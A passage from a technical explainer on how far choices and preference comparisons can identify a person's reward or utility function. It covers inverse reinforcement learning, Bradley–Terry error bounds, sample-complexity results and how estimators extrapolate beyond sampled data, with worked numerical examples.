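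A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state. This rules out the button reward, and in the two-state example a noisy person's choices then determine r₁ − r₀. Call two states linked if the person could reach either in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues show that, when each action has a predictable effect, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if these links connect all the states, directly or through others. The condition fails, for example, when mornings and evenings strictly alternate. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to every morning's reward and subtracting 1 from every evening's changes no decision.

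The assumption can also conflict with the data. In the two-state example, any state-only reward implies that the person makes mistakes equally often in both states. If they press the wrong button 29% of the time in state 0 and 10% in state 1, no state-only reward fits.

### What different kinds of judgement leave open

Other kinds of data leave different aspects of the utility function undetermined. The results below, all from Skalse and colleagues, assume unlimited data from one environment. A fragment is any finite part of a trajectory.

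| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best, including changes of scale, shaping and the size of each shortfall |
| Noisy actions, with a known noise level | Potential shaping; how reward divides among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |
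| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible transitions only |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves zero and the order of the rewards |
| Choices between gambles over trajectories | Scale; shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes reveals the size of a utility gap. Someone who never errs chooses A over B every time, whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. But noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the mistakes follow the model's formula exactly and the observer knows the exact frequency of each verdict, both of which are strong assumptions.

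Comparing fragments fixes the zero point, because an observer can ask whether a single step is better than nothing. Complete trajectories do not allow this comparison. Shaping shifts the totals of two complete trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount, so it does not change how they compare.

The row for gambles corresponds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with total discounted reward as the utility function. Choices between gambles are enough to find the best policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons give only a ranking, which may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain, as in the umbrella example.

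If someone acting optimally never enters some states, a record of their choices also leaves the rewards there almost undetermined. Those rewards only have to be low enough that the person would not have done better by going there.

Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each determines something the other doesn't. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from one environment leave similar things undetermined, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

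### A second environment or discount factor

Comparing people who discount the future differently can reveal whether an action is attractive in itself or for where it leads. In the two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the place reward and the button reward both predict that the person presses the right button 71% of the time. The predictions differ for someone with the same reward function but γ = 0.5. Under the place reward, this person presses the right button 62% of the time, because reaching state 1 one step sooner is worth only 0.5. Under the button reward, the figure is still 71%, because the penalty for the wrong button is immediate.

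Cao and colleagues prove that two such records can identify the reward up to a constant if the two people share one reward function and the observer knows both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. The two settings must also be different enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition: identification fails if one potential in the first setting and another in the second could change the reward in exactly the same way. With 10 states and 5 actions, the two potentials would have to satisfy 50 equations with only 20 unknowns. That is usually impossible if the actions have sufficiently varied effects, but easy if they don't affect what happens next.

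Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem of that size, giving their program the exact policy and transition probabilities so that sampling error could not affect the results. With one policy, for γ = 0.95, six runs from different starting points all reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but failed to recover the true reward. When they added a second policy, for γ = 0.25, the program consistently recovered the reward up to a constant, and the remaining errors were about ten times smaller than with one policy.

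With a finite sample, two settings can satisfy the condition and still be too similar to be useful. If the second person in the two-state example had γ = 0.89, the two explanations would predict success rates of 70.9% and 71.1%. The observer would need nearly 200,000 button presses to reduce the standard error to half the gap between these predictions, compared with about 120 if γ were 0.5.

A deadline can distinguish the two rewards, as a second discount factor can. On the last step, someone who cares only about being in state 1 has no reason to prefer either button, while someone with the button reward still presses the right one 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues show that changes in behaviour near the end can identify the reward up to a constant. This requires a reward function that stays the same over time, a known final reward and enough variety in the paths the person can take.

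The choice of environments matters as well as their number. In an example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), two grids have the same features but different layouts. Unlimited feedback in the first grid gives a reward that works in both, while unlimited feedback in the second leaves ambiguities that can cause failures in the first. Transfer may not require full identification of the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that data from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer, even if the reward remains partly undetermined.

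### Inferring attitudes to risk

All of these results assume that people care only about the expected total of their rewards. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) considers someone who also cares about risk. In its example, a person who has already earned either €0 or €100 must choose between a certain €50 and an even chance of €200 or nothing. A cautious person might take the €50 if they have nothing so far, and gamble if they already have €100. A standard IRL model can represent this pattern only if the state includes past earnings, and Lazzati and Metelli object that the reward would then not transfer to new environments.

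Lazzati and Metelli instead treat the reward, such as money, as known and infer a utility function U over its total, a problem they call utility learning. They assume that the person maximises the expected value of U(total reward), and that U is continuous and increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, where H is the largest possible total.

A choice in one environment again gives only an inequality. In another of their examples, H is 2. The first action gives a total of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4. The second gives 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. The person picks the first, although its average is lower (1.35 compared with 1.40). Since U(2) = 2, the choice implies that U(1.5) is at most (2 + 2U(1))/3. A risk-neutral utility, with U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.5, violates this inequality. Utilities with U(1) = 1 and U(1.5) = 1.3,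 or with U(1) = 0.2 and U(1.5) = 0.3, satisfy it. The choice gives no direct evidence about totals that cannot occur in the task, such as 0.5.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit the observed behaviour yet share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. They also prove that, even without any change, a policy that is almost optimal under one can lose at least 1 unit of utility under the other.

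More environments help here too. In the first section's example, someone who prefers a 95% chance of 10 units to a certain 8 shows only that u(8) is at most 4.75. If they prefer the certain 8 when the chance is 85%, u(8) is at least 4.25. Offering every probability in between would narrow it to 4.5. Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for sequential tasks with at least three states, two actions and two steps. An observer who knew all the person's deterministic optimal policies, for every set of transition probabilities and rewards, could identify U uniquely, but only for totals between 0 and H. Lazzati and Metelli leave aside the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility function together.

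## How fast error falls inside the sampled region

A finite sample gives only estimates of the choice frequencies that the previous section took as known. The usual guarantee of their accuracy is that, with n observations, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the n needed to achieve this for a given ε and δ.

If someone answers the same question n times independently, the standard error of the observed frequency is proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many answers. Some estimates of a whole utility function also improve at this rate, but others have much weaker guarantees, depending on what the observer assumes about the function and how they measure the error.

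### Estimating the feasible reward set

Metelli and colleagues study how many observations it takes to estimate the feasible reward set. Their tasks last H steps and have S states and A actions. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change from step to step. The observer can name any state, action and step, and then sees a next state drawn from the true transition probabilities and an action that the person takes in that state.

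Error is measured by the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets of reward functions, which is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to its closest match in the other. The distance between two reward functions is the largest difference between their values at any state, action and step. An error of 0.1 therefore means that every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most 0.1 everywhere. Even when the error is small, the observer may still be very unsure of the true reward, because the set can contain very different reward functions.

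Metelli and colleagues prove that in some environments any method needs a number of observations of at least the order of

H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε².

For a task with 10 steps (H), 100 states (S) and 5 actions (A), H³SA is 500,000. If the observer wants an error (ε) of at most 0.1, dividing by ε² gives 50 million. If the observer wants that accuracy with 95% probability (1 − δ), this is multiplied by log(1/δ) + S, or about 3 + 100, which gives about 5 billion samples, up to a constant factor.

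An error in a transition probability can change an action's value by up to about H times the size of the error, because up to H steps of reward may follow. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate to about ε/H, which takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. The third factor of H comes from allowing the probabilities to differ at every step, and it disappears if they stay the same. The observer must estimate the probabilities for each of the SA combinations of state and action. The S in the bracket reflects the number of possible next states in each estimate.

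The proof uses environments that are hard to tell apart. In one of them, all actions but one lead to each of two final states with equal probability. The remaining action makes the first state slightly more likely, and the person doesn't take it. The observer can't work out which rewards would justify avoiding this action until they find out which action it is.

The missing constant makes a large difference. The theorem gives explicit constants only for tasks with at least 12 steps and for δ of at most 1/32. With H = 12 and δ = 0.03, the formula gives about 9 billion observations, but the theorem guarantees only that some environments require at least about 1.8 million. Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple method that samples every state, action and step equally often, and their upper bound for it is about 775 billion. The two bounds grow at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors,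 but the number needed could lie anywhere between them. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how the requirement grows than for estimating its size. When S is large, for example, doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the requirement.

In the main theorem, the observer already knows the person's policy, so all the samples go towards learning how the environment responds, and someone with an exact simulator wouldn't need them. Learning the policy can take far fewer observations, because the feasible set depends on which actions the person ever takes and not on how often they take them. If the person always does the same thing in a given state and step, one observation of each state-step pair is enough, which is 1,000 observations in the 10-step example. Rare actions take more observations to detect. If the person takes some action in a state only 1% of the time, the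 observer needs about 300 observations of that state to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A small error in the estimated set also means that some reward function in the set has optimal policies that lose at most a multiple of Hε, measured by the true reward. The guarantee doesn't identify that function, and Metelli and colleagues leave open how accurate a single reward is when a rule such as maximum margin picks it from the set.

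Assuming that reward depends only on the state can make the reward identifiable, but with finite data it can also make the estimate unstable. Suppose that pressing red leads to state X 50.5% of the time and pressing green leads there 50% of the time. Otherwise, both lead to state Y. The person presses red, so X must be at least as good as Y. If the probability for red is estimated from a sample as 49.5%, the same choice implies that Y is at least as good as X. When the true rewards are 1 for X and −1 for Y, every reward function in the estimated set is off by at least 1 for at least one of the two states.

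If the reward could depend on the action, a tiny bonus for pressing red would explain the choice, and the estimated set would barely change. With a state-only reward, more data will eventually correct the mistake in any one environment, but no sample size is enough for all environments, because the real difference between the buttons could always be too small for that sample to detect. Metelli and colleagues find similar jumps in the estimated set when the reward must stay the same over time, or when the best action must beat the others by a minimum margin. With a required margin, a small sampling error can leave no feasible reward.

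All of this assumes the observer can query any state. Someone who can only watch complete trajectories may almost never see certain states, and in that case can't keep the largest error small. For that setting, Metelli and colleagues suggest weighting errors by how often a policy visits each state, and using the policy that gives the largest weighted error.

### Large state spaces and reward compatibility

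A hundred states is very few, since a state that records 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible values. A bound that grows with the number of states, S, therefore soon becomes useless. A standard remedy is to assume that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features, so that observations in one state also provide information about others with similar features.

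Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that this is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently. Even if the observer can ask what the person would do in any state, and the person always makes the same choice in a given state, the number of questions needed grows at least in proportion to S. The features help predict how the world responds, but not what the person would do in a state that nobody has asked about, and each such choice can rule out further reward functions.

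If the observer already knows the person's policy, the bound no longer depends on the number of states, S. The observer only has to explore the environment, which takes at most about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 10 features, H = 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.3 billion episodes.

Few observers know the whole policy, so Lazzati and colleagues change the target. Instead of asking whether the person's policy is exactly optimal under a reward function, reward compatibility measures how close to optimal it is. For a proposed reward r, the shortfall is

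(value of the best policy under r) − (value of the person's policy under r).

In the two-state example from earlier sections, the person leaves state 0 at once and stays in state 1. If a proposed reward gives 0 in state 0 and −0.001 in state 1, the best policy is to stay in state 0, which is worth 0. The person's policy is worth −0.009, a shortfall of only 0.009. With a reward of −1 in state 1, the shortfall would be 9. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although a tiny error in the data could account for the first shortfall.

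The shortfall is easier to estimate than the feasible set because the value of the person's policy is an average over what they do, so states they rarely visit hardly affect it. When the reward is linear in the features, this value depends only on the person's average features, which Abbeel and Ng's method also relies on. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the shortfall and classifies the reward as compatible or not. In linear problems, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on S, and the observer doesn't need to know the policy in advance. Without features, the lower bound is again of order H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², now counted in whole episodes, and CATY-IRL matches it up to logarithmic factors. The 2025 paper *Reward Compatibility* extends the approach to imperfect demonstrators and previously collected data.

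Changing the target reduces the amount of data needed, but it doesn't make the reward any more identifiable. The zero reward, the place reward and the button reward from the previous section all have a shortfall of zero.

### Comparisons with known features

One error bound for preference learning shrinks at the benchmark rate. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that utility is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights of limited size, and that the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The observer estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from n comparisons.

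The bound concerns the utility gap between the two options in each comparison. Take the difference between the estimated gap and the true one, square it, average over all the pairs in the data, and take the square root. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is at most

(C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a fixed constant and γ is a number that becomes very small if utility gaps can be large. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, apart from any change in the pairs themselves. The number of comparisons also has to grow with the number of features. With 4,000 features, √(d/n) reaches 0.1 only at 400,000 comparisons, before multiplying by C/γ.

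The bound limits the error only in directions in which the data vary. Suppose a train journey's utility depends on speed, comfort and price, and the two journeys in every comparison differ by one unit of speed but have the same comfort and price. The average error in the estimated utility gaps is then the error in the weight on speed. More comparisons of this kind make that weight more accurate, but they provide no information about the weights on comfort and price, which can be badly wrong even when the estimate satisfies the bound.

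The weight on a feature can be learned even if the feature varies little between options, but this takes more comparisons. Suppose comfort also differs by 0.1 in each pair, sometimes in favour of the faster train and sometimes the slower one. An error of 1 in the weight on comfort then changes the predicted utility gap by only 0.1, so learning this weight as accurately as the weight on speed takes about 100 times as many comparisons. If the faster train were always one unit more comfortable, the data would determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately.

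The matrix Σ records this variation by averaging the products of the feature differences in each pair. The squared error is eᵀΣe, where e is the vector of errors in the weights. Weight errors in directions where the differences are always zero add nothing to it. If each option has its own utility and no shared features, the bound controls every gap in utility only if the comparisons link all the options, directly or through others.

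Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a case with four options in which the bound holds, but choosing the option with the highest estimated utility still loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. In the same case, a pessimistic chooser, who marks down options that the data cover poorly, loses less as the number of comparisons grows.

The bound also applies to comparisons of whole trajectories, with each feature summed over the steps. Developers often ask annotators to rank several answers at once, then split the ranking into pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that estimates from these pairs still converge, but that fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when the sample is large. For language models, the features typically come from the network with its last layer removed. The theorem assumes these features are fixed, but developers usually train them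 too, so the bound does not cover errors in the features.

### Continuous preferences that fit but do not converge

If the features are known, the observer only has to find d numbers. Without them, the observer has to rely on general properties such as continuity, and the number of dimensions matters much more. Suppose the observer can learn the exact value of a utility function with Lipschitz constant L at any point they test. With one good and tests spaced h apart, the error between tests is at most Lh/2, so halving it takes twice as many tests. With ten goods, the observer has to halve the spacing along all ten axes, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many tests.

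Real choices give only a ranking, and a ranking that fits all the data can be wrong in the limit. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give an example in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1 and the person always prefers the larger. A utility function that falls steeply from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rises steadily back to 1 at x = 1, ranks all the numbers above 1/k correctly. If a finite experiment never offers 0, its smallest tested number is positive, so the function fits every choice once k is large enough. As the experiment grows, the observer can keep fitting the choices with such functions by increasing k. In the limit, the estimate ranks all positive numbers correctly but treats 0 as no worse than any of them.

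Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever the person prefers, some sequence of estimates fits all their choices and converges to indifference between all options.

To prevent this, the observer has to restrict the class of preferences they consider. Each preference must be locally strict: whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y such that the first is strictly better than the second. This rules out thick regions of indifference. The class must also be closed, meaning that a sequence of preferences in it can't converge to one outside it. Expected utility preferences over a fixed list of prizes satisfy both conditions, once the observer excludes the preference that is indifferent between all lotteries. So do preferences for more of every good that also satisfy a weak form of transitivity.

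Any sequence of preferences that fits the choices converges to the true preference if the tested options come arbitrarily close to every possible option and the experiment eventually offers every pair of them. When people make mistakes, Chambers and colleagues use the preference that contradicts the fewest choices as their estimate. This estimate also converges if the experiment draws pairs at random from the whole space, ties have probability zero, and people choose the better option more than half the time. The observer doesn't need to know the formula that generates the mistakes.

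Their guarantee about speed depends on how rich the class of preferences is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of choice problems for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. In the running example, a person choosing between 8 units for certain and a probability p of 10 units gambles if p is above u(8)/5. Either answer to a single question is possible, depending on u(8). But no value of u(8) would make someone gamble at p = 0.8 and refuse at p = 0.9, so the VC dimension is 1. If it were infinite, the class could fit every pattern of answers to arbitrarily large sets of questions, including patterns that consist mostly of mistakes.

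For random lotteries over m fixed prizes, Chambers and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed is at most of order

log(1/δ)/η^(8(m−1)+4k),

where η is the error in the utilities after fixing their scale and zero point. The number k describes the mistakes. It is 0 if the better option always keeps some minimum advantage, and 1 if the advantage shrinks in proportion to the utility gap when the gap is small, as it does under Bradley–Terry. With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, so halving the error could take about a million times as many choices.

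The bound from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao covers the same problem, because expected utility is a weighted sum of the prizes' probabilities. It requires only four times as many choices, partly because their estimator uses the exact Bradley–Terry formula, whereas the other estimator tolerates almost any pattern of mistakes. The proof behind the larger figure may also be loose, since it gives only an upper bound.

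### Recovering the utility function itself

Even if the estimated ranking converges to the right one, the estimated utility function may not. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows this with expected utility, where the utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. In the running example, u(0) = 0, u(8) = 4.5 and u(10) = 5. If the estimate after k rounds of data is 1 + u/k, every estimate predicts all the person's choices correctly. After one round, the three utilities are 1, 5.5 and 6. After 100 rounds they are 1, 1.045 and 1.05, and in the limit they are all 1, which would mean the person is indifferent between all amounts.

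The utility function here is unique, but the estimates still fail, so uniqueness doesn't guarantee that choices reveal the function, as economists often assume. Requiring every estimate to have the same overall size doesn't help, because the observer can adjust the added constant to compensate. Fixing two values, such as u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 5, rules out the sequence, but to do this the observer must already know that the person prefers 10 units to none.

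Chambers and colleagues therefore work with money and assume monotonicity, meaning that a person never prefers a gamble that is worse in every respect. They fix utility at 0 for the smallest amount and 1 for the largest, and prove that the estimated utilities converge to the true ones if the estimated preferences do. The result covers expected utility and several models of people who are unsure of the probabilities.

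Monotonicity also lets each observation constrain the options around it. If u(6) = 4 and u(8) = 4.5, then u(7) must lie between 4 and 4.5, even if nobody has tested it. If the person prefers 8 units to some gamble, they can't prefer the gamble to 9 units. Monotonicity also rules out sequences like the one that overrated 0, because every function in that sequence falls before it rises.

Their Theorem 3 gives a rate for noisy choices between bundles of d goods. It defines the utility of a bundle x as the amount u(x) for which the person is indifferent between x and a bundle containing u(x) of every good. For example, if someone is indifferent between 4 apples with 9 pears and 6 of each, the first bundle has a utility of 6. The set of possible bundles is convex and compact (compact here means that it is bounded and includes its edges). The experiment draws pairs at random from all parts of this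 set, and every utility function considered is Lipschitz with the same constant. The estimate is the function that agrees with the most choices.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error anywhere in the region is at most

C(K√(V/n) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n))^(1/d),

where V is the VC dimension and C and K are constants that don't depend on the sample size. The expression inside the brackets falls as 1/√n, so the bound falls as n^(−1/(2d)). Halving it takes 4 times the data in one dimension and about a million times in ten.

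The proof supports only a slower rate than the theorem states. Suppose the estimate is wrong by Δ about some bundle. Because the functions are Lipschitz, the estimate is also wrong throughout a ball around that bundle, and the ball's volume is proportional to Δ^d. A comparison exposes the error if one bundle comes from this ball and the other has a utility between the true and estimated values. The proof uses a region of such second bundles whose volume is also proportional to Δ^d, so the share of random pairs that expose the error is proportional to Δ^(2d). With two goods and an error of a tenth of the range, this is about 1 pair in 10,000, before constants. The theorem's rate requires a share proportional to Δ^d, but the last line of the proof has Δ^(2d), which gives a rate of n^(−1/(4d)).

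| Goods | Data needed to halve the bound, from the theorem | Data needed to halve the bound, from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 256 times |
| 5 | 1,024 times | About 1 million times |
| 10 | About 1 million times | About 1 trillion times |

In the first row, there is only one good and nothing to estimate, because the person is indifferent between x and u(x) units of the same good, so u(x) = x. For preferences that stay the same when all quantities are scaled by the same factor, the theorem itself gives the slower rate, without requiring a shared Lipschitz constant.

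Both columns give an upper bound. The true error may fall much faster, and Chambers and colleagues give no lower bound that would rule this out. In the noise-free calculation, ten goods required 1,024 times as many tests, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from the number of dimensions alone.

The rate also requires a finite VC dimension, which the Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee. With two or more goods, an observer could pick many pairs of almost equally good bundles, and small bumps in u could reverse any combination of those comparisons. The class of all increasing functions with a given, sufficiently large Lipschitz constant therefore has an infinite VC dimension. For a class like this, the theorem still guarantees that the estimate converges, but it gives a rate only for narrower classes, such as families of functions with a few adjustable parameters.

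Theorem 3 also makes a demanding assumption about mistakes. People must choose the better option with a probability above a fixed level greater than 50%, such as 60%, however close the two options are. The Bradley–Terry model violates this condition because a utility gap of 0.1 gives a probability of only 52.5%, and smaller gaps bring it closer to 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the choice model that most reward models use.

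The bound also holds only if the experiment samples every part of the region with at least some minimum density, and it doesn't cover bundles outside the region. Stronger assumptions about utility can relax the sampling requirement. In their earlier paper, Chambers and colleagues point out that comparisons within a small convex set of lotteries with an interior determine an expected utility maximiser's preferences over all lotteries with the same prizes.

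## Predicting utility outside the sampled region

An observer whose estimate is accurate for amounts between 0 and 10 may still need to predict the utility of 30. In the running example, the judgements give u(0) = 0, u(8) = 4.5 and u(10) = 5, and none involve an amount above 10. The possible values of u(30) depend on what the observer assumes about the shape of u.

### Continuity alone gives no bound

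Continuity is too weak to limit the prediction at all. To prove this, suppose the judgements fix u exactly at a finite list of outcomes, and let z be an outcome that isn't on the list. Let f be any continuous function with the right values at the listed outcomes, d(x, z) the distance between x and z, and δ the distance from z to the nearest listed outcome. For any number c, define

g(x) = f(x) + (c − f(z)) × max(0, 1 − d(x, z)/δ).

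The second term is a tent centred on z. It is zero at distance δ or more from z, so g equals f at every listed outcome and fits every judgement about them, including judgements about gambles. The tent's height at z is c − f(z), so g(z) = f(z) + c − f(z) = c. g is continuous because f and the tent are. Since c could be any number, the judgements put no limit on u(z).

For example, let f stay at 5 for all amounts above 10. A tent centred on 30 starts at 10 and ends at 50. Depending on the tent's height, u(30) can be a million or minus a million, and u will still fit every judgement. This would be true even if the experiment had determined u at every amount from 0 to 10.

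The general version is Tietze's extension theorem, which *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) includes among its background lemmas. A continuous function on a closed set (a set that includes its own edges) always extends to a continuous function on the whole space. If we add the point z to the sampled region, the function is still continuous on a closed set whatever value we give it at z, so it still extends to the whole space.

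The proof also works between tested amounts. A tent centred on 9 has to fit between 8 and 10, but it can be any height. Denser sampling narrows the tents without limiting their height, so an error bound needs a stronger assumption even inside the sampled region.

### The Lipschitz envelope

A limit on the slope rules out tall, narrow tents. If u is Lipschitz with constant L, each tested outcome xᵢ gives an interval for u(z), and u(z) must lie in all of them:

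maxᵢ [u(xᵢ) − L·d(z, xᵢ)] ≤ u(z) ≤ minᵢ [u(xᵢ) + L·d(z, xᵢ)].

As functions of z, the two sides are the McShane–Whitney extensions, also called the lower and upper envelopes. Both fit the data and obey the limit L, so the interval can't be narrowed without a further assumption. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between them to measure how strongly the data constrain a prediction.

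With L = 1, the value at 10 puts u(30) between 5 − 20 = −15 and 5 + 20 = 25. The value at 8 allows −17.5 to 26.5 and the value at 0 allows −30 to 30, so neither narrows the interval. Each unit beyond 10 lowers the lower envelope by L and raises the upper one by L, so the width grows by 2L per unit, reaching 40 at x = 30 and 180 at x = 100. The envelopes are much closer together between tested amounts. At x = 9, they are 4 and 5.5.

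Two assumptions about the person narrow the interval at 30. If more is always better, u(30) can't be below u(10) = 5. If returns also diminish, each extra unit adds no more than the one before. The units between 8 and 10 add 0.25 each on average, so the 20 units beyond 10 add at most 5 in total.

| Assumptions | Lowest possible u(30) | Highest possible u(30) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | No limit | No limit |
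| Lipschitz with L = 1 | −15 | 25 |
| Lipschitz with L = 1; more is better | 5 | 25 |
| Lipschitz with L = 1; more is better; diminishing returns | 5 | 10 |

The three data points are the same in every row. However many further judgements we collected between 0 and 10, the second row would stay at −15 to 25, because u(10) already limits u(30) at least as tightly as the utility of any smaller amount would. If we assume diminishing returns, an extra data point can help. For example, if the person's choices showed that u(9) = 4.8, the last slope would be 0.2 and the upper limit would drop from 10 to 9. This is possible only because the assumption connects slopes inside the sampled region to slopes outside it.

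In the last row the Lipschitz assumption no longer narrows the interval, because the other two assumptions already give 5 to 10. But either of those two can fail. Someone can have too much salt, and without "more is better" the interval becomes −15 to 10. Returns don't diminish for someone who needs 30 units to buy a ticket home and finds anything less nearly useless. Judgements about 0 to 10 units might not reveal either failure.

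Diminishing returns also make the upper limit sensitive to sampling noise. Suppose the estimate of u(8) is 4.4 instead of 4.5. The last slope becomes 0.3 and the limit at x = 30 rises from 10 to 11, so an error of 0.1 inside the sampled region causes an error of 1 outside it. At x = 100, the same error raises the limit by 4.5.

The Lipschitz assumption requires the observer to choose both L and a way to measure distance. The data put no upper limit on L, so the choice of 1 has to come from elsewhere. With L = 2, the interval at 30 would run from −35 to 45. Choosing a distance is easy for amounts of one good but much harder for job offers or essays. If two outcomes are at distance zero, the Lipschitz condition forces their utilities to be equal, as *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* notes. So if the distance leaves out something the person cares about,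 outcomes that differ only in that respect will get the same estimated utility.

The midpoint of the two envelopes is the single prediction with the smallest worst-case error. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, build an estimator for noisy readings from this midpoint. A curve that passes through every reading won't converge if the noise is normally distributed, because the largest error in the sample keeps growing as the sample does. They therefore average nearby readings before computing the envelopes. They prove that the error then shrinks everywhere in the space, but only if there are readings close to every point. In the running example, the midpoint is 5 for every amount above 10, and at x = 30 it could be off by as much as 20 in either direction.

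### How common estimators extrapolate

Most estimators return one prediction without listing the alternatives. Their behaviour far from the data depends on the class of functions they use.

A linear model keeps the same slope outside the sampled region. The least-squares line is within 0.3 of each of the three data points, but it predicts 15.6 at x = 30. This exceeds the limit of 10 set by diminishing returns, which a straight line can't represent. A model that is linear in a transformed feature continues the shape of that feature instead. The best-fitting multiple of ln(1 + x), about 2.07 ln(1 + x), is within 0.05 of the data and predicts 7.1 at x = 30. The curve 9x/(x + 8) fits all three points exactly and also predicts 7.1. However, the logarithm has no upper limit, while the other curve never reaches 9.

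A Gaussian process starts from a prior distribution over functions. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at x and x′ are related. If the prior mean is zero and the observations are free of noise, the prediction at z is

k(z, X) K⁻¹ y,

where y lists the observed values, K contains the kernel between every pair of observed points, and k(z, X) contains the kernel between z and each of them. A stationary kernel depends only on how far apart two points are, and the usual ones fade to zero with distance. Far from the data, k(z, X) is then close to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean.

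With the common kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/50), the predictions in the running example are 3.1 at x = 15, 0.7 at x = 20 and 0.002 at x = 30. The model fits the data perfectly but predicts that 30 units are worth about the same as none. A different prior mean would change that, but the researcher would have to supply it. The model's uncertainty also returns to the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the 95% interval is about −10 to 10 at both x = 30 and x = 3,000, while the Lipschitz interval keeps widening over that distance.

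Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the input left the training range, and straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions there. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they did extrapolate linear functions when the training data covered every direction. When one input never varied in training, the networks made large errors even on linear functions.

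Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found an exception to the linear pattern for new points close to the origin. Other types of unit don't necessarily avoid the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured divergence on both sides of the data for GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. The shape of a GELU suggests that a network of them would diverge on only one side, because each unit flattens out on one side and becomes linear on the other.

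In the running example, a ReLU network that continued the last slope would predict 10 at x = 30. If the person has diminishing returns, u(30) can be at most 10, so any error would be an overestimate. This error can keep growing as the amount increases.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, changes how the network extrapolates. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained until their predictions stop changing. Averaged over random starting points, these networks make the same predictions as a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. Without normalisation, the kernel grows with the size of the input, and for some datasets the predictions grow without limit. A single normalisation layer keeps them bounded for every dataset. In tests on small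 ordinary networks, predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data without normalisation, but soon levelled off with it.

The bound depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, for some normalised networks, no single bound covers the outputs of all the parameter settings that minimise error on the data. Even when the bound applies, a prediction that levels off is correct only if the person's utility levels off too.

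| Estimator | Prediction at x = 30 | Prediction at x = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the Lipschitz envelopes | 5 | 5 |
| Straight line | 15.6 | 51.8 |
| Multiple of ln(1 + x) | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 9x/(x + 8) | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian process with the kernel above | 0.002 | 0 |
| Network that continues the last slope | 10 | 27.5 |

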